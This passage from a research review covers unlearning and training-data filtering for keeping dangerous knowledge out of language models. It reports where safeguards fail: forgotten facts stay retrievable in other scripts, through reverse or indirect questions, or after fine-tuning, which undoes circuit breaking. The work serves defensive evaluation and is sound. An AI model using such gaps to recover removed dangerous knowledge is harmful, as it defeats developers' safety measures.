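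This is good evidence that different languages can reach the same stored fact, but weaker evidence that unlearning removes it. The three largest effects between languages all involve English, German and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet and would usually spell an author's name the same way. A model that learned to refuse whenever it saw a particular name would produce the same pattern without losing any facts. Xiang and colleagues also compared hidden states before and after unlearning, and found that the similarity between languages barely changed until the later layers. They read this as suppression close to the output, though they acknowledge that similar states don't prove the model is retrieving the same fact.

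Skow and colleagues taught models facts in six languages and then unlearned them in three. When they chose the three languages whose hidden states on unrelated questions best matched those of the other three, the models' remaining access to the facts in those other languages was 8–27% lower than with an average choice. Similarity between hidden states therefore helps predict where forgetting will spread, as one would expect if models retrieve a fact in partly the same way across languages.

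Lizzo and Heck (2026) ran the most direct test in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. Their method, UNLEARN, works on the weights rather than on the probability of an answer. It trains the model on the data to be forgotten in each language, finds the directions in which the weights change, and separates them from directions that other tasks need. Lizzo and Heck then split these directions into a part shared across languages and a part specific to each. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing the part specific to one language mostly affected only that language.

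That is what partial coupling would look like in the weights. But the forget set contained 400 questions about 20 authors, so the common part covers many facts and can't be taken as the record of any one. The result also depends on a single unlearning method. Standard unlearning methods mostly failed Lizzo and Heck's test even when both the unlearning and the testing were in English.

Script also affected whether unlearning in English carried over to other languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested Llama 3 after UNLEARN had removed facts in English. To pass, the model's answers had to be statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model that never learned the facts. Llama 3 passed in Spanish, in Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari.

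### When forgetting spreads too far

Shao and colleagues asked whether the effect of unlearning stays where it should. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on facts about events that happened after its release, in ten languages. They paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, so a fact about Hurricane Helene might have a counterpart about Hurricane Milton. Six methods then unlearned the targets in one language at a time, with retain examples in that language only. These are the average overlaps with the right answers for four of them:

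| Model | Targets, same language | Targets, other languages | Neighbours, same language | Neighbours, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retrained without the targets | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
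| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores in other languages stayed above those in the language used for unlearning. But every method's average score fell below that of the retrained model, which had never seen the facts, so by that standard the methods usually removed too much. For example, SimNPO's overlaps give a residual access of (0.164 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208), or about −0.08.

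The averages combine very different results for different languages. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left an overlap of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.009 in Bengali. Deleting a single shared record would not produce such a one-way effect.

Testing neighbouring facts shows how much of the spread to other languages is damage to knowledge that wasn't targeted. Gradient ascent destroyed these facts along with the targets. NPO and SimNPO preserved them in the language of unlearning but lost much of them in the other nine, so the retain set's protection was as language-specific as forgetting often is. SimNPO was still partly selective. If a model that had never learned the neighbouring facts would also score about 0.21, SimNPO erased roughly 60% of the gain from learning them, compared with all of the gain for the targets.

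Shao and colleagues also tried to make the model forget facts in one language and keep them in the rest, but none of the six methods could do this. Even with the method that preserved the most, average overlap in the other languages fell from 0.807 to 0.179.

Shao and colleagues' models had learned every fact in all ten languages, so they could have stored ten separate records of each. If they had, and unlearning had affected only one record, the other nine should have survived. Skow and colleagues' facts, learned in a single language, were less likely to be stored separately, yet they often did survive in other languages. The most likely reason for this reversal is that the unlearning was stronger in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Skow and colleagues stopped each method as soon as it had removed about 95% of the access in one language, while forgetting in Shao and colleagues' models went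 well past the level of retraining. How far forgetting spreads therefore depends on the strength of the unlearning as well as on how the model stores facts.

Unlearning a fact in every language removes it more fully than unlearning it in English alone, but it also damages the model's answers. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in English only, models that had learned them in several languages still gave the full answer 55% of the time. Unlearning in all six languages of each set reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 17%.

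### Are invented facts stored like facts from pretraining?

In all of the cross-language tests, the models learned the facts through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. This lets researchers control what each model has read and in which language. But Lizzo and Heck point out that a model may represent personal information from pretraining differently from fictional facts added later.

Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model tied facts to the surrounding text instead of the name, and a fact learned from one fixed question and answer may likewise depend on that wording. Shi's results also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to output a new fact without properly connecting it to what it has already learned. Unlearning might easily block such a fact in its original wording but have little effect on other prompts that elicit it.

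Pretraining could make the problem worse in another way. The pretraining text mentions Pelé's birthplace in many languages and under more than one name, so a model may store extra copies that unlearning in one language would miss. The same variety could also make the model's representations of his names more similar, which would help forgetting spread between them. The tests on Stephen King and Elon Musk show that incomplete forgetting also happens with real facts, but they didn't compare names or languages.

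To compare facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in fine-tuning, researchers could invent two matched groups of facts about people who each have two names with no words in common. They would put one group in the pretraining text and add the other by fine-tuning, with the same number of mentions and the same variety of wording. They could then make the model unlearn each fact under one name, stop at the same level of forgetting for both groups, and ask for the fact under the other name. They would also need to test the person's other facts and facts about similar people, to distinguish forgetting the target fact from wider damage to the model's knowledge.

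## What does this imply for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Suppose a developer wants a model to discuss Pelé's career but not be able to say where he was born, with his birthplace standing in for dangerous knowledge. If the model stores the birthplace once for all of Pelé's names, one deletion could remove it everywhere, but an imprecise method may damage a representation that other facts about him depend on. If the model stores it separately under each name, the useful knowledge is safer, but the developer has to find every name, spelling and translation that retrieves the fact. If storage is partly shared, the developer faces both problems.

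Shared storage makes a fact easier to unlearn, but it makes mistakes more serious when the developer instead filters the fact out of the training text. Suppose a filter deletes every document that gives the birthplace of "Pelé" but misses a few that use only his birth name. Those few documents could teach the model his birthplace under all his names if it stores facts once, whereas a model that stores them separately would learn it only under the birth name.

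### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. They tested the models on a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge.

Their filter has up to two stages. The first looks for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents that this stage doesn't flag stay in without further checks. The second stage is a small classifier that reads the flagged documents and puts back those it judges harmless. For the main pretraining text, the researchers used only the blocklist and discarded everything it flagged, 8.4% of the documents. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, one version of the filter again discarded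 everything flagged, which was 9.4%, and another used the classifier and discarded 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training.

The filtered models scored near chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. On multiple-choice questions, filtering did less well than *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states for unwanted text. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking and not filtering. Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two work better together.

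These results don't show how well filtering covers rarer names, and the questions didn't vary names or languages. A blocklist matches strings, so a document that uses different words for the same things never reaches the classifier. Removing only explicit statements of a fact isn't enough, since Oji and colleagues' model kept much of its Persian accuracy when trained without any sentence that named both subject and object.

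*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the classifier. A filter with those rates would catch 980 of 1,000 dangerous documents, miss 20, and wrongly flag about 1,250 harmless ones. The 20 misses might be a random sample, or they might be every dangerous document in one language. Overall recall would be 98% in both cases, but in the second the filter would have caught nothing dangerous in that language.

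### Confining the knowledge to one part of the network

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network for the unwanted knowledge. When the model trained on text labeled for removal, they blocked or reduced updates to the other weights in the chosen layers. After training, they deleted the part they had set aside.

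In one of their experiments, the effect of labelling one token spread to unlabelled ones. They trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed what it learned from predicting the token "California", with a space before it, through a single number in the hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number were the routed token, then "California" without the space and the fragment "Californ", and then Oregon, Colorado and Texas. The method had picked up other spellings without needing labels for them, but it had also picked up other states, so deleting that number might damage useful knowledge about Texas.

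Training on labelled text builds features in the set-aside part of the network. When the model later trains on similar unlabelled text, those features are already active and help with the prediction. The other weights then have less error to correct, so they learn less of the unwanted knowledge, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called *selective gradient masking*, which treats three kinds of text differently:

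| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | All | Only the set-aside ones |
| Keep | All except the set-aside ones | All except the set-aside ones |
| None | All | All |

They tested it by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To imitate a classifier that misses things, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They then asked how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need in order to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the deletion:

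leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens but kept only as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

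The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so they used much the same words as the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss everything that uses a certain rare name or language. Absorption would then depend on whether the model already represented the missed name much like a labelled one, which also determines whether it stores facts once or separately under each name. Gaber and colleagues' models learned nothing in one copy of English from facts in the other, so labelling one copy would probably have had little effect on the other. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots, but it studies behaviour learned in reinforcement learning (training by reward), not facts under different names.

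Shilov and colleagues tested more realistic labelling errors with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled whole articles by topic, so an article outside the biology category could still contain biology. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens after either masking or this stricter filtering, but 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that redirects hidden states. Masking needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

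A developer may not want to lose the knowledge altogether, since a vaccine laboratory needs virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own small module beside the ordinary MLP in every layer:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the ordinary MLP and the other E's are modules. Each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not. One training run can therefore produce both a model with virology knowledge for the laboratory and a model without it for the public. Filtering would need a separate run for each model.

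In their main test, Roland and colleagues gave an 800-million-parameter model modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then measured how far through its training an ordinary model would be when it predicted the removed subjects as well as the test model did. A lower percentage is better. When every document had a label, the modules closely matched filtering. When half the labels were missing, the figure was 60% for the modules and 85% for filtering. General skill with language helps a model predict any text, so the figure can be high even for a removed subject.

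The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is still small. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that can separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. The half that kept its labels was again not a test of one missing name or language.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Once a model has learned dangerous knowledge through ordinary training, the developer has to rely on unlearning, which often leaves a fact accessible in other languages. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods with SUITE, a benchmark that checks whether a method has forgotten too little or too much.

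One of SUITE's four topics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. SUITE has three kinds of question for each of 25 facts about it. For one fact, the direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question, which leaves out the name, is how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Each question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the answer from the model.

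Peleg and colleagues first trained several methods on a narrower set, with only direct questions to forget, and then on SUITE's own training questions, which include reverse ones. The table gives the percentage of facts that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed. JensUn++ is their own method, which trains the model to give a polite refusal even if it has already begun the answer:

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form | Any form, after SUITE training |
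|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who asked only direct questions would think RMU had removed 24 of the 25 facts. But the model still gave 80% of the facts when asked indirect questions, which replace the name with a description, and all of them when asked reverse questions. The reverse questions are probably easier, because a model that knows only that a shuttle called Challenger broke apart could answer many of them. The indirect questions don't have this problem, because they ask for the same details as the direct ones.

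Training on more kinds of question helped every method except RMU. With NPO, the model revealed 92% of the facts in response to reversed questions after the narrow training, and none after the SUITE training. The training didn't include the indirect questions, so improvements on those reflect forgetting that carried over to descriptions. JensUn++ also remained effective when Peleg and colleagues added unfamiliar prompts, including some in French and Spanish. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, though, and the earlier evidence suggests that forgetting fails to spread most often when the script changes.

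Forgetting too much was just as common. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight. After the narrow training, the model answered 16% with NPO and none with the other three methods in the table. Most methods even damaged the model's handling of the word itself. Asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, and after unlearning only the JensUn++ model still did. Every capitalized "Challenger" triggered RMU's forgetting, but lowercase "challenger" did not. RMU had tied the forgetting to a string, which explains why the model could still answer questions that used a description instead of the name, and why it failed on harmless uses of the word.

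SUITE's broader training, which included facts to keep, repaired much of this damage. Llama scored 44.0% on the most closely related facts before JensUn++ removed all four topics one after another, and 38.7% afterward.

Choosing which facts to list is also a problem. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. The average probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the listed facts and from 0.996 to 0.624 for the five omitted facts. For facts about other authors, it fell to 0.658. Nearly all the loss on the omitted facts was therefore general damage to the model, and removing some facts about an author hardly affected the other facts about that author.

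That is reassuring for useful knowledge, but it means the developer can't remove a subject by listing a sample of it. Listing everything imaginable can also do harm. When Kim and colleagues added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for other authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. Adding aliases and translations that the model can't use might do similar harm, so it makes sense to check first which ones it can use.

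### Facts that other facts can restore

A model can sometimes work out a fact it no longer recalls. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. If a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can infer that they are siblings. The paper uses the term *supporting path* for a set of facts that together imply the target, which is the fact to be forgotten, and *deep unlearning* for removing the target along with its supporting paths.

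The simplest approach is to delete every supporting fact, but that wastes useful knowledge. A path fails if any one of its facts is missing, so it is enough to delete at least one fact from each. Wang and colleagues choose the cheapest such set, known as a *minimum cut*, and use the model's confidence in each fact as the cost of deleting it. In an invented example, the model's confidence is:

| Parent | Is Ron's parent | Is Ginny's parent |
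|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly | 0.8 | 0.7 |

There are two paths, one through each parent. Deleting all four facts would remove a total weight of 3.0. The minimum cut deletes only the two facts about Ginny's parents, which have a total weight of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and keeps the facts about Ron's parents.

To score the result, they treat a path as only as strong as its weakest fact. If the weakest confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score for that path is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong, the score is 1. They removed 100 facts from each of two models, and these are the average scores for NPO with a retain set, along with the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same:

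| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B, path score | Nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the benefit with little downside, but on Gemma it left many paths usable. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

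The score measures how well the model retains the supporting facts, so a low score doesn't prove that the model would combine them. Wang and colleagues also merged aliases before looking for paths, such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter, two names for one character in the novels. A model might lose a supporting fact under one of her names and keep it under the other, and the path score would not reflect this.

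Dangerous capability also includes knowing how to do things, which is hard to describe with fact triples. For example, a model that has forgotten that yeast makes dough rise could still write a good bread recipe, because it has learned the steps from thousands of others. Removing those steps would mean removing much of what it knows about cooking. Cloud and colleagues give this overlap as one reason to confine knowledge during training, since a filter broad enough to catch everything relevant could make the model useless in the whole field. The evidence about aliases is also less useful for procedures, because a procedure has no single subject whose names a developer could list.

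### Testing every form

An evaluation should ask for the same knowledge under aliases and descriptions, in both directions, and in several languages and scripts. It should also combine these variations, since a rare name in another script may have a different effect from either change alone. The answer format also matters, as Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice results showed. For procedures, the evaluation has to test whether the model can complete a harmless task of the same kind.

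Here is an invented result for Pelé's birthplace. Before unlearning, the model answers correctly 90% of the time in every form, and a model that never learned the fact guesses it 2% of the time:

| Form of the question | Correct after unlearning | Share of access removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Pelé", in English | 2% | 100% |
| "Pele", without the accent | 2% | 100% |
| Birth name, in English | 4% | 98% |
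| "The only man to win three World Cups" | 3% | 99% |
| Reverse: which World Cup winner was born in Três Corações? | 5% | 97% |
| "Pelé", in Portuguese | 2% | 100% |
| Persian in Latin letters | 6% | 95% |
| Persian in its usual script | 88% | 2% |
| **Average** | **14%** | **86%** |

The method worked almost perfectly in seven forms and failed completely in the eighth, Persian script, but an average of 86% removed suggests that it worked fairly well in all of them. Weighting the forms by ordinary use would hide the failure even more. If only 1% of questions were in Persian script and the other forms were equally common, questions would still retrieve the knowledge only about 4% of the time on average. The developer should therefore report the result for every form and pay most attention to the worst.

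The developer can avoid exaggerating the worst result by using half of the questions to find the worst form and the other half to measure it. Small samples can also make a form look closed when it isn't. If a model gets 0 out of 25 independent questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

An adequate test also needs the example's two comparison figures, along with checks on Pelé's other facts, other footballers and the Portuguese midfielder who shares his name. A method that made the model refuse to answer whenever "Pelé" appeared would do well in several rows of the table but fail all the checks that use the name.

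An unlearning method that works on one model may work less well on another, even if both were trained on the same data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when that dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The order also affected whether the lost probability moved to paraphrases of the same response. The responses were stock refusals, so facts may behave differently. But if the same holds for facts, unlearning could leave a fact retrievable through different wordings in two models with identical training data, and a developer would have to repeat the whole test after each change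 to the training.
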